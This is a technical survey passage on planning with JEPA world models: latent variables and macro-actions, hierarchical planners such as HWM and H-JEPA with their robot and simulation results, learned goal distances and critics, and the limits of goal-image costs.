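Sometimes the future is uncertain because the agent can't see part of the present. For example, a ball hidden behind a box may already be rolling. *UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) represents the state as a density matrix, a tool from quantum physics that can represent different degrees of belief in several possibilities. Its predictor rotates this matrix in a way that provably preserves the total uncertainty, so predicting several steps ahead can't erase it.

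Radha and Goktas tested whether UWM-JEPA could predict the direction of a hidden velocity five steps ahead. It was right 77% of the time, against 53% for a recurrent network of the same size, which always gave the more common answer. UWM-JEPA still reached 73% without the actions, so most of its advantage did not depend on information about what the agent did. It learned to use actions only when a simulator supplied the outcomes of actions the agent had not taken, which recorded video can't provide. These tests measured prediction, and no planner chose the actions.

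### Do macro-actions count?

Some newer planners search over macro-actions, short learned codes that each stand for a sequence of low-level actions. Researchers often call these codes latent too. LeCun wrote that there is "no conceptual difference between an action and a latent variable", and his design has the actor explore both. On that reading, a JEPA that plans with learned macro-actions already has the latent variable he asked for.

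Latent variables and macro-action codes are alike in some ways. Both are extra inputs to the predictor, and the same software can search over either. Both also need a limit on how much information they carry, because a macro-action code that fully described the resulting state would let the predictor work without using the current state.

But the agent controls only its macro-action, so it should pick the one with the lowest cost. If it chose the ball's direction, *z*, in the same way, it would pick a future in which the ball stays clear, score the straight path at 0 and go straight even if a collision were almost certain. Instead, it has to average over the possible values of *z* or guard against the bad ones. A planner with macro-actions and a deterministic predictor still predicts only one future for each choice, so it doesn't address uncertainty.

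Codes learned from unlabelled video are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues cite Genie, a video model that inferred "latent actions" from internet videos without any record of what the players pressed. A code like this describes what changed between frames, which in ordinary footage could include the ball's roll as well as the hand's movement. It would be a latent variable in LeCun's sense, because the model infers it from the outcome. A planner that treated the whole code as its own action would plan as if it could choose which way the ball rolls. To use such codes safely, it would have to separate the agent's actions from other changes, and recordings without action labels don't distinguish them.

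## Hierarchy: planning at several time scales

Macro-actions let a planner work in longer steps, though they do little about uncertainty. LeCun asked for this ability in 2022 in his third question, about levels of abstraction and time scales. The JEPA planners described so far are *flat*, meaning they search for a single sequence of short movements that leads all the way to the goal.

### Two ways flat planning fails

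Long plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. If a robot arm had only three options at each step, there would be 81 four-step plans and about 43 million sixteen-step plans. Sixteen steps is only four seconds at V-JEPA 2-AC's rate of four frames a second.

Flat planning can also fail on a short task if the robot has to move away from the goal first. Suppose a cup is 10 centimetres to the left of the robot's hand, and a tray is 20 centimetres to the right. The goal image shows the hand at the tray, holding the cup. The cost is the hand's distance from the tray plus the cup's distance from the tray, so it starts at 20 + 30 = 50. The hand moves 10 centimetres per step.

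| Plan | Final cost |
|---|---|
| Right, right | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| Left and grasp, right | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Left and grasp, right, right, right | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead chooses the first plan and arrives at the tray without the cup. The hand then stays there even after replanning, because any movement away from the tray raises the cost.

A planner that looks four steps ahead can find the third plan, but near misses score no extra points. If the fingers miss the cup, the hand reaches the tray empty and the plan scores 30, the same as the shortcut. Sampling planners concentrate on the best plans they have drawn, so they tend to settle on the shortcut.

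### Conditions in place of movements

In LeCun's stacked design, an upper-level "action" is a condition for the level below to meet, such as having the hand closed around the cup. The lower level searches for movements that meet it. In the example, when the subgoal is "hand at the cup", the first step to the left already lowers the cost, so even a planner that looks only a short way ahead reaches the cup.

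Hierarchical planners existed before 2022, but they lacked important parts of this design. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026), which LeCun co-authored, earlier hierarchical agents in reinforcement learning, such as Director, depended on rewards, while hierarchical model-predictive control mostly worked with a few hand-chosen quantities or known physics. The paper introduced HWM, which plans at two time scales from camera images and trains without rewards. The common claim that hierarchy is unbuilt is therefore out of date, even for JEPA planners.

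### HWM: two time scales, one representation

HWM adds a second action-conditioned predictor to an existing world model. Both predictors use the same state representation. In the robot version it comes from V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder, and the lower predictor follows V-JEPA 2-AC's design. The upper predictor trains as follows:

1. The training procedure takes a segment of a recording, up to four seconds long, and marks three waypoints in it: the start, the end and a random moment in between.
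2. A small network, the action encoder, compresses all the movements between two neighbouring waypoints into a macro-action of four numbers.
3. The upper predictor takes the state at one waypoint and the macro-action, and predicts the state at the next waypoint.
4. Training lowers the absolute difference between this prediction and the encoding of the real frame, adjusting the predictor and the action encoder together.

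Planning starts at the top. With *s* the current state and *s*(goal) the encoding of the goal image, the upper planner looks for macro-actions that minimize

‖Pred₂(*s*, *m*[1], …, *m*[H]) − *s*(goal)‖₁.

The first state in the best plan becomes the subgoal *g*. The lower planner then looks for ordinary movements that minimize

‖Pred₁(*s*, *a*[1], …, *a*[h]) − *g*‖₁.

The arm carries out the first movement, the camera takes a new image, and both levels plan again. On the robot, each level plans two steps ahead. The upper level's plan has 8 numbers (2 × 4) and the lower level's has 14 (2 × 7), while the flat planner's six-step plan has 42 (6 × 7).

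The lower level must reach the predicted state *g*, but its planner can do so with different movements from the ones the macro-action summarizes.

HWM's upper planner failed to find valid plans when the macro-action was too small. When the macro-action was too large, the planner proposed subgoals that could only be reached by a detour, which the lower planner could not manage. Plans matched expert movements less well when each run of movements was summarized by the hand's net displacement. This measure leaves out detours, since going down to a cup and back up again produces almost no net displacement.

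Longer steps also reduce accumulated error. On held-out DROID recordings, the lower predictor was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper predictor beyond 1.5 seconds. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower predictor had to run up to 16 times and the upper one once.

### HWM on a real arm

In a test on a Franka arm, HWM received only an image of the final state and the hand's pose in that state. The flat planner had the same lower-level architecture and training data as HWM.

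| Task | HWM successes | 95% interval | Flat V-JEPA 2-AC successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup | 35 of 50 (70%) | 55–82% | 0 of 50 | 0–7% |
| Pick up and place a box | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45–74% | 0 of 50 | 0–7% |
| Open or close a drawer | 25 of 35 (about 70%) | 54–85% | 10 of 35 (about 30%) | 15–46% |

Of the seven drawer tasks, the flat planner succeeded only on the two that needed just a straight push or pull. HWM solved five, including some where the hand had to move down before it moved sideways. Its remaining failures came mostly from misjudged depth and near misses, and its developers suspect that coarse subgoals leave out details needed for precise movement.

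The intervals understate the uncertainty about success rates in new situations, because the 50 trials with each object were five repetitions of ten arrangements, and repetitions usually gave the same result. HWM succeeded in most repetitions for seven of the ten cup arrangements. If each arrangement is counted once, the same kind of interval runs from 35% to 93% for HWM and from 0% to 31% for the flat planner, so HWM's advantage is still clear.

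#### Why flat V-JEPA 2-AC scored zero

V-JEPA 2-AC's earlier pick-and-place success rates, 80% for a cup and 65% for a box, came from tests in which Assran and colleagues supplied two intermediate goal images. The first showed the object in the robot's grasp and the second showed it near its destination. The planner followed a fixed schedule, pursuing the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal image for 4. People therefore chose the intermediate goals, which would be the upper planner's job in a hierarchical system.

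The HWM paper confirmed this explanation by giving the flat planner one hand-made image of the grasp. The flat planner then succeeded 80% of the time with each object, and HWM did the same when given that image. The V-JEPA 2-AC predictor was therefore good enough for the task, but the flat planner needed an intermediate target. Using its own subgoals, HWM succeeded 70% of the time with the cup and 60% with the box.

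A better predictor may also help. RoboJEPA, with eight billion parameters, completed 27% of its pick-and-place trials from a single final image, so planning from one image can succeed more than 0% of the time.

#### Comparison with vision-language-action models

The HWM paper also reports tests of three vision-language-action models on the same arm. Octo, which received the same kind of goal image as HWM, never completed a pick-and-place. With hand-made subgoals, it succeeded 20% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box. On the drawers it scored 43%, better than the flat planner.

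The two other models took written instructions. π₀-FAST placed the cup 52% of the time and the box 18% of the time, and π₀.₅ scored 68% and 36%. HWM's 70% on the cup is effectively a tie with π₀.₅, but its lead on the box is larger. HWM used about 77 times less training data.

The written goals made the comparison uneven. The π models did not reliably understand colours or words such as "platform". After trying several prompts, the developers put a plate at the target position, because "put the cup on the plate" worked. But these models had an extra camera on the robot's wrist that HWM did not use. None of them had trained on the test scene. They have no drawer scores because the robot broke the drawer during Octo's trials.

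### Longer tasks and an independent test

In simulation, HWM's developers varied the length of the task directly. They applied the method to DINO-WM on Push-T and increased the number of time steps between the start and the goal:

| Time steps from start to goal | Flat DINO-WM | DINO-WM with HWM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

HWM's advantage over flat planning grows with distance, although its success rate still falls. Model size doesn't explain the advantage, since a flat model with 98 million parameters scored 15% at 75 steps, while HWM, with 94 million, scored 61%. HWM also got better results than flat planning with as little as a third of the computation.

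In mazes with new layouts, HWM raised PLDM's success rate on the longest routes from 44% to 83%. But flat PLDM reached 63% on these routes in the same paper's comparison of model sizes, so the gain may be closer to 20 points than 39.

An independent reimplementation, *vjepa2-hwm*, reproduces part of the result. Its developer trained an upper predictor on the public DROID recordings and tested it on held-out episodes. One long prediction was more accurate than a chain of short ones at every time span from a quarter of a second to four seconds. For goals three seconds away, the two-level planner's first movement also matched the recorded movement slightly better than the flat planner's. Both matches were weak, with cosine similarities of 0.116 and 0.079, where 1 would mean the same direction.

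In a simulated task where the arm had to reach an object, both planners failed all 20 trials. Replacing the predicted subgoals with encodings of the real future frames gave almost the same result in the offline test, so the subgoals probably weren't the problem. At the start of an episode, the lower planner tended to choose almost no movement, and a good upper level can't make up for that. These failures don't refute the Franka results, because the reimplementation used different data and training details and ran its closed-loop trials in a simulator.

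### H-JEPA: a representation for each level

HWM plans at two time scales, but both levels use the same representation. In LeCun's design, stacked JEPAs drop more detail at each level. Zhang, Terver and colleagues built such a stack in *H-JEPA* (October 2026), which LeCun co-authored too.

The lowest level is LeWorldModel. Level 2 takes every second state from level 1 and passes it through its own encoder, and further levels repeat the pattern. In the main simulated tests, one prediction covers 5 time steps at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 20 at level 3. Each level also has its own action encoder, which combines the actions below it into a macro-action *m*. For level 2,

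*s*₂[t] = Enc₂(*s*₁[2t]),

*L*₂ = ‖Pred₂(*s*₂[t], *m*[t]) − *s*₂[t+1]‖² + λ × SIGReg(*s*₂).

The prediction error is averaged over several steps. SIGReg, the anti-collapse penalty from LeJEPA, is applied to each level separately. Training lowers the sum of all the levels' losses, so a prediction error at the top level also adjusts the encoders below it.

Because its subgoals come from another representation, the lower level can't compare its own predicted states with them directly. It first encodes those states upwards. If *ŝ*₁ are the states that level 1 predicts for a candidate sequence of movements, and *g*[1], …, *g*[K] are the subgoals from level 2, the lower planner minimizes

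‖Enc₂(*ŝ*₁[2K]) − *g*[K]‖² + β Σ ‖Enc₂(*ŝ*₁[2i]) − *g*[i]‖²,

where the sum runs over the earlier subgoals, from *i* = 1 to K − 1, and β sets their weight. When the agent replans after each new image, K is 1 and only the first subgoal counts.

The lower level therefore only has to match what the upper encoder kept. If the upper encoder has dropped the positions of a walking robot's legs, any leg position is acceptable as long as the body reaches the right place. This is closer to LeCun's idea of a condition than HWM's subgoals are, since those are complete states in the lower level's representation.

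#### Results by depth

Zhang and colleagues tested up to four levels in simulation, with 50 tasks per environment and three training runs. In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. In the four-room task, a dot has to get past doors that may be closed, and a second dot moves independently.

| Environment | Flat LeWorldModel | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
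| Visual AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| OGBench-Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

Splitting the task in time and using more abstract representations at higher levels both seem to have helped in the ant maze. Along expert routes, the distance to the final goal often stalled or rose, while the distance to the next subgoal fell almost steadily. At level 1, all distant places looked about equally far from the goal, but at higher levels the distance shrank smoothly along the corridors. A version of HWM with three levels and one shared representation succeeded only about half as often as H-JEPA.

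Abstraction alone wasn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues kept flat planning and used a higher-level representation only to measure distance to the goal, the three-level model reached at most 22%.

On Push-T, a second level helped slightly, but a third and a fourth made results much worse. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is too little training data. Each training clip has to fit within one recording, and a three-level model needs clips of at least 61 time steps, while Push-T recordings average 125. The three-level model therefore trained on only 58% as many transitions per pass through the data as the flat model, and the four-level model on 14%. The Cube results weaken this explanation somewhat, since the four-level model there trained on only 42% as many and still succeeded 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the explanation by collecting longer Push-T recordings.

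The best training data may also differ between levels. In a separate two-level test on the ant maze, they trained level 1 on random exploration, froze it, and then trained level 2 on goal-directed walking. This model succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the best model whose levels were trained together. When they swapped the two kinds of data, the model succeeded 2% of the time.

#### When higher levels drop detail

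Zhang and colleagues used probes to check what information each level retained. In the ant maze, the ant's pose became harder to recover at higher levels, while its position in the maze remained easy. In the four-room task, the higher levels lost information about the independent dot, which sometimes jumps to a random place.

This happened only where the data contained clearly different time scales. In the ant maze, the four-room task and a simulated humanoid, the fastest part of the state changed 3 to 13 times as fast as the slowest. In the manipulation datasets Push-T, Cube and DROID, where the hand and the object tend to move at similar speeds, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and level 2 kept nearly everything that level 1 kept. For robot arms, stacking JEPAs has not yet produced the increasingly abstract states LeCun expected, although planning at two time scales still helps.

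#### Robot data without a robot

Zhang and colleagues also trained H-JEPA on DROID, but they did not run it on an arm. The first attempts failed because the scene in DROID changes between recordings but the background stays the same within each one. The encoder could therefore make prediction easy by representing the background and ignoring the arm. As in the two-ball test, SIGReg did not prevent this. They fixed the problem with an *inverse-dynamics* loss, which trains a small network to recover the action from two successive states, so the encoder has to represent what the action changed.

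The plans were scored on 16 recorded pick-and-place clips by how closely the hand's planned path followed the expert's. Keeping the arm still scores 0%, and the expert's path scores 100%. Two-level H-JEPA scored higher than both the flat model and a version of HWM with one shared representation.

The DROID result is evidence that the hierarchy plans better paths, but not that it completes more tasks, because the score doesn't show whether the robot would have grasped anything. When Zhang and colleagues checked the score on the simulated cube task, no attempt below a certain threshold succeeded, but most above it also failed. In a simulated drawer task, higher scores did go with more progress.

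### What HWM and H-JEPA leave unbuilt

HWM has controlled a real robot arm, but it uses one representation for both levels. H-JEPA has a separate representation for each level but has not controlled a real robot. Combining these capabilities would mean running H-JEPA in a closed loop, where the robot acts, takes a new image and replans. Zhang and colleagues name this as a next step.

LeCun's first open question in 2022 was whether anyone could train a hierarchical JEPA from video. Both systems need recordings that include the robot's actions. On DROID, Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the inverse-dynamics loss with one that needs no action labels and rewards states for changing over time. The predictor, which still received actions as input, then responded to them, but by the end of training the plans were not clearly better than keeping the arm still.

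The levels also don't plan together. H-JEPA trains them jointly, but at planning time the upper level chooses a subgoal before the lower level searches for a way to reach it. If the subgoal is out of reach, the upper level gets no signal of this, although replanning from a new image may produce a better subgoal. HWM's developers suggest using the lower planner's results to improve the upper plan.

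Neither system learns where one stage of a task ends and the next begins. HWM's robot version trains on waypoints chosen at random times, and H-JEPA uses fixed strides. In LeCun's example of a trip to Paris, the taxi ride and the flight take very different amounts of time, so fixed strides would not match the stages of the journey. Both papers suggest learning from segments that follow the structure of the task. Other systems get subgoals from a language model or a symbolic planner, a job LeCun assigned to the configurator.

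Finally, both systems predict a single next state for each macro-action. This is a greater limitation at the upper levels, because they predict further ahead and more can happen in the meantime. H-JEPA drops unpredictable things from the upper representation, as it did with the jumping dot. That was harmless because the dot had no effect on the task. If a person were walking across the robot's path, the upper planner would need to account for several places where the person might be.

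## Goals and trained costs

HWM and H-JEPA produce their own subgoals, but a person still supplies the final goal as an image. If *s*(goal) is the representation of that image and *ŝ*[H] the one predicted at the end of a candidate sequence of actions *a*, the planner minimizes

*J*(*a*) = ‖*ŝ*[H] − *s*(goal)‖².

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM use this goal-image cost as written, and V-JEPA 2-AC sums absolute differences instead of squared ones. The cost needs no training, but it assumes that states with similar representations are only a few steps apart, and the prediction loss does not enforce that.

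Suppose a dot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. A wall separates columns 4 and 5, with a door at row 9, and the goal is the square (5, 0). Suppose also that the encoder recovers the dot's position perfectly, so the representation is its two coordinates.

| Where the plan ends | Squared distance to the goal | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), just behind the wall | 1 | 19 |
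| (5, 4), in the goal's room | 16 | 4 |

The planner chooses the first plan and leaves the dot behind the wall, much as a flat planner brings the hand to the tray without the cup. One fix is to use subgoals, and another is to change what the distance measures.

### Distances that count steps

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, a January 2026 paper from LeCun's group, trains the encoder so that the distance between two representations approximates the cost of getting from one state to the other. Every step away from the goal costs 1. If *s*′ is the state that follows *s* in a recording, and *d* is the distance between representations, training compares

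*d*(*s*, *g*) with 1 + γ *d*(*s*′, *g*),

where *g* is a goal and γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99, the two squares in the example should end up at distances of about 17.4 and 3.9, which puts them in the right order.

The recordings came from random movement, so most of them take roundabout routes. The loss therefore penalizes a distance that is too long much more than one that is too short. If two recordings pass through the same state and the comparison gives 5 for one and 9 for the other, an ordinary average would be 7. Giving errors on the long side nine times the weight brings the distance to 5.4, close to the value for the shorter route.

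The tests used two simulated environments, a square room divided by a wall with a door and mazes with layouts not used in training. The tests in both used model-predictive control. One variant replaced the ordinary distance with a quasi-distance, which can be different from *s* to *g* than from *g* to *s*.

| How the encoder learned | Wall, small moves | Wall, large moves | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
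| Prediction, with VICReg-style terms | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Cost to reach the goal, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Cost to reach the goal, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Quasi-distance and prediction together | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The quasi-distance did best everywhere, although its lead in the maze was only about seven tasks out of 80. The ordinary distance did worse in the maze than the standard JEPA. Training the encoder on both objectives together also lowered performance, so the best models learned the distance first and the predictor afterwards. This fits poorly with LeCun's proposal, in which learning to predict is supposed to produce the representation.

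The learned distances are probably least accurate between states that are far apart. With γ = 0.99, one extra step adds 0.96 to the distance when the goal is 4 steps away but only 0.05 when it is 300 steps away. Noise easily hides such a small difference. The paper suggests a hierarchy of representations as a remedy.

The method is also biased in random environments. If the 5 and the 9 depended on which way a ball rolled, the distance would still settle at 5.4, and the planner would choose actions as if the lucky roll were likely.

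### Straightening and recalibrating the space

Other groups change the geometry of the representation without teaching it any cost. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, another paper that LeCun co-authored, start from the observation that a recorded movement usually traces a sharply curved path through representation space. Such a path can bend back until its two ends almost touch, even though 20 steps separate them. If *v*[t] = *s*[t+1] − *s*[t] is the change over one step, they add the penalty

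1 − (*v*[t] · *v*[t+1]) / (‖*v*[t]‖ ‖*v*[t+1]‖).

This measure is 0 when two successive changes point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Lowering it straightens the path, so the straight-line distance between the path's ends gets closer to the path's length.

For each maze, the researchers mapped the distance from a target to every other position and compared it with the length of the shortest route found by a search algorithm. After straightening, the two closely matched, even though the training recordings did not follow efficient routes. The researchers also built a maze where touching the right wall teleports the agent to the left side, so positions on opposite sides look far apart but are only a few steps from each other. In the example they show, the planner uses the teleporter to reach its target.

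The success rates below are for a gradient-based planner. The middle column gives results for frozen DINOv2 with a small trainable network, called a projector, on top.

| Environment | DINOv2 alone | With projector | With projector and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 77% | 91% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Medium maze | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| Push-T | 66% | 79% | 85% |

In the medium maze and on Push-T, most of the gain comes from the projector. This may be partly because training for prediction straightens paths somewhat even without the penalty. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) adds the penalty to LeWorldModel and finds clearer gains on the cube and two-room tasks than on Push-T, where LeWorldModel's paths were already fairly straight.

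The straightened distance is still symmetric. Knocking a cup off a table can break it in one step, and no action can restore it, but the distance between the two states is the same in both directions. For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest quasi-distances, which can differ by direction.

#### Information that the distance ignores

Auxiliary heads, such as the one that fixed the two-ball task, keep physical quantities in the representation. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that this may not be enough, because a representation can contain a quantity that doesn't affect the distance.

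Suppose one number in the representation tracks the lighting and has variance 1, while another tracks the block's angle and has variance 0.01. Between two random states, a number with variance λ adds 2λ to the squared distance on average, so the lighting adds 2 and the angle 0.02. A probe can multiply the second number by 10 and recover the angle perfectly, but the angle still makes up about 1% of the planning cost.

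For many pairs of frames, the SCALE method computes the squared distance between the two representations and the squared distance between the two true states. It then adds 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances to LeWorldModel's loss. The true states come from the simulator and are used only during training.

The table shows how well the distances in LeWorldModel and DINO-WM agreed with true state distances before any correction, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. It then gives success rates, each averaged over five settings of the planning test. The control is LeWorldModel with an auxiliary head that predicts the same state variables.

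| Task | Agreement, LeWorldModel | Agreement, DINO-WM | LeWorldModel | SCALE | Control | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

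SCALE beat the control on four tasks, but by a wide margin only on Two-Room. The control was slightly ahead on Push-T, so making the state readable seems to help where the exact pose matters.

On Push-T, DINO-WM's distances agreed with the true ones far better than LeWorldModel's, yet DINO-WM succeeded least often. Its prediction error, relative to the spread of its own representations, was about eight times LeWorldModel's. The planner measures the distance to the goal from the predicted state, so an accurate distance helps little when the prediction is wrong.

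On a real robot, SCALE would also need somebody to measure where the objects are, which a simulator provides for free.

#### A curved space

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *GeoWorld*, replace the ordinary distance with a hyperbolic one. They map V-JEPA 2's representations into a ball where the distance between points *u* and *v* is

*d*(*u*, *v*) = (1/√*c*) arcosh(1 + 2*c*‖*u* − *v*‖² / ((1 − *c*‖*u*‖²)(1 − *c*‖*v*‖²))),

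and *c* sets how strongly the space curves. With *c* = 1, moving outwards from the centre to 0.1 covers a distance of 0.20, and moving from 0.85 to 0.95 covers 1.15. Space therefore expands rapidly towards the edge, much as a tree has more branches the further out one goes, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to suit states that form a hierarchy.

GeoWorld's tests use instructional videos instead of robots. Given the start and end of a task such as replacing a memory chip, the model has to name the three or four actions in between, in order. At the largest model size, GeoWorld beat V-JEPA 2 in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 4.4 percentage points. On one of the two video collections, its success rate with three actions and image goals was 47.5%, compared with 45.6% for V-JEPA 2. These gains are small and the test doesn't involve grasping anything, so GeoWorld is weak evidence about planning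 for robots.

### Good predictions, bad plans

A wall is the clearest case in which a model can predict every step correctly and still plan badly. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains LeWorldModel on whether the agent can get from one state to another within *h* steps, which is what a planner with limited time needs to know.

The RC-aux method adds a small network R(*s*, *s*′, *h*) that outputs the probability that *s*′ follows *s* within *h* steps. Its training labels come from the recordings. If *s*′ came 8 steps after *s*, the label is "yes" for *h* = 10 and "no" for *h* = 5. Pairs from different recordings are labeled "no". Without examples like the *h* = 5 one, the network could ignore *h* and only check whether two frames came from the same recording. RC-aux also replaces LeWorldModel's one-step prediction loss with a rollout loss.

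During planning, RC-aux changes the cost to

*J* × max(*m*, 1 − λR),

where *m* is a small floor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much R matters. R is the highest probability that the network gives, at any state along the plan, of reaching the goal in the steps that remain.

In the wall example, if λ is 0.85 and the plan that ends in the goal's room has R = 0.95, that plan's cost falls from 16 to 3.1. If the plan that ends behind the wall has R = 0, its cost stays at 1, so the planner still chooses it. Adjusting the cost can't correct a badly wrong distance, so the training also has to reshape the space.

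Li and colleagues compared RC-aux with a LeWorldModel that had received the same amount of extra training:

| Task | LeWorldModel, trained longer | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| Two-Room | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The gains on Reacher and Cube are smaller than the variation between test groups, so the clear improvements are on the two tasks where walls matter. On Wall, multi-step prediction alone raised success to 69.6% and reachability training alone raised it to 60.0%. Using both gave 74.8%, which rose to 83.6% when the planner also used R. This is still below the 96% that Li and colleagues list for DINO-WM.

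The extra network worked less well, with 63.6% on Wall, when trained to estimate the number of steps instead of answering yes or no for a given *h*. Both versions learn from the routes in the data. If the data doesn't include the short route to a nearby goal, the network will treat that goal as out of reach.

### Which of these methods trains a critic

LeCun's critic learns to predict intrinsic cost (IC) from a stored state. With δ the delay between the state and the cost, training lowers

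(Critic(*s*[t]) − IC(*s*[t+δ]))².

If a robot arm overloads its shoulder two seconds after gripping a heavy kettle at full stretch, the critic learns to give the moment of gripping a high cost. A planner that looks only one second ahead can then avoid that grip.

Value-guided planning comes closest to LeCun's critic among the JEPA planners. Its distance predicts future cost and is learned from recorded states, with a fixed cost of 1 per step. One small difference is that its training target includes its own estimate one step later, as TD-MPC's does, whereas LeCun's uses only the cost the agent actually incurred. The larger difference is that its cost depends only on reaching a goal, so the critic can't predict an overloaded joint, for example.

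RC-aux's network R is also a limited kind of critic, since it predicts whether the agent will miss a deadline. Its labels come from looking up what happened later in a recording, which is very close to LeCun's procedure.

Temporal straightening and SCALE only provide a better distance. Their training fits either the angles between successive changes or the differences between states, and involves no cost. The same is true of GeoWorld, although Zhang and colleagues describe part of its training as optimizing a value function. The "reward" in that part is the negative of the predictor's error, so the training makes predictions more accurate but doesn't teach the model to predict the cost of any state.

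A perfect count of the remaining steps, however the model learned it, can serve as a critic if every step costs the same, but it can lead to the more costly route if they differ. Suppose the goal is 4 steps away across a wet floor, where each step costs 10, or 6 steps away across a dry one, where each costs 1. A planner that minimises the step count would take the wet route, at a total cost of 40, instead of the dry one, at a cost of 6. A critic trained on the actual costs would lead it to the dry route. None of the planners in this section has an intrinsic cost from which a critic could learn this. JEDI does train a critic, but on game rewards, as MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC do.

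### Goals without a picture

It is often impossible to photograph a finished job before doing it. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for such a photograph by adding a second predictor to a frozen LeWorldModel. The new predictor takes the current representation, but no action, and predicts the representation 25 steps later in a successful attempt. LeWorldModel's planner uses that prediction as a subgoal and searches for movements that reach it, and the cycle repeats after 25 steps. HWM's upper level instead searches over macro-actions to reach a given goal.

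Masip and colleagues tested FF-JEPA on Push-T, with 256 episodes per condition. The figures are for the version that generates subgoals with a diffusion model:

| Condition | Flat LeWorldModel, with goal image | FF-JEPA, without goal image |
|---|---|---|
| Last 25 steps of a recorded attempt | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| Last 75 steps of a recorded attempt | 3.5% | 91.8% |
| Random starting position | 0% | 82.4% |

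With 200 good demonstrations instead of 8,318, success from random starts was still 76.2%. The second predictor's demonstrations need no action labels, so video of successful attempts would be enough once the world model exists. In some failures, the predicted subgoal was a poor image of the scene or left out the agent.

FF-JEPA has no trained cost. Its goal is set by its demonstrations, because the second predictor was trained only on attempts that put the T in one target position. A different position would require new demonstrations, whereas a planner with a goal-image cost would need only a new image. The results come from a single simulated task.

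#### Goals in words

Words would be a more natural way to state a goal than an image. If a text encoder placed "the cup is on the tray" near the images that fit it, the planner could use the encoded sentence in place of *s*(goal) in the cost. But the sentence is true of many states, with the cup at any angle and anywhere on the tray, while a goal image shows only one. A good cost would be low for all the states that fit the sentence.

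So far, researchers have mostly shown that JEPA representations can be turned into words. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and trained it to answer questions about videos, but their robot planner still used goal images. H-JEPA's developers also leave language goals for future work. Zhang and colleagues note that, in tests on instructional videos, written goals typically require a system built on a language model. Vision-language-action models such as π₀.₅ already take instructions, but they don't plan through a JEPA.

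### What a goal image leaves out

A goal image shows only the end state, so it can't express a condition on the path, such as "do not spill." Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup to a tray, and the goal image shows the cup there. One plan keeps the cup level and another tips it on the way. If the cup is opaque and the spill lands outside the picture, both plans end in the same image and get the same cost. Adding up the cost over the whole path doesn't solve this, since the distance to the goal depends on the cup's position and may hardly depend on its tilt.

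The picture also cannot express a preference, such as how much slower the arm should move to be gentler. Yet it specifies details that nobody cares about, such as the arm's pose and the positions of other objects. If somebody has since moved a plate, the planner counts its new position as an error.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, used a JEPA world model to choose among candidate trajectories for a car, based only on the distance to a goal image. The goal image was the frame that the car's camera recorded 4 seconds later, so the model had information that a car on the road would not have.

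Over 12,146 test scenes, with 256 candidate trajectories per scene, the chosen trajectories scored 84.1 out of 100 for driving quality. When the score also included safety terms, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, it fell to 67.3. The goal was the point where the real drive had ended, but the planner could take a different route there. With 8,192 candidates, the scores rose to 86.5 and 72.9, narrowing the gap only from 16.8 points to 13.6.

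Zhu and colleagues point out that this kind of planning does not explicitly optimize for safety. They fine-tuned a model with the same pretrained projector to imitate human drivers, and it scored 85.4 with the safety terms included. Imitation probably helped because the human drivers had accounted for the other cars and the kerb.

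## Intrinsic cost: fixed drives and guardrails

AD-E2E-JEPA chose some unsafe routes because its cost measured only the distance to a goal image. LeCun's design has a place for rules such as "do not hit anything": the intrinsic cost, the part that training never changes. LeCun writes the total cost of a state *s* as

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*), where IC(*s*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) and TC(*s*) = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*).

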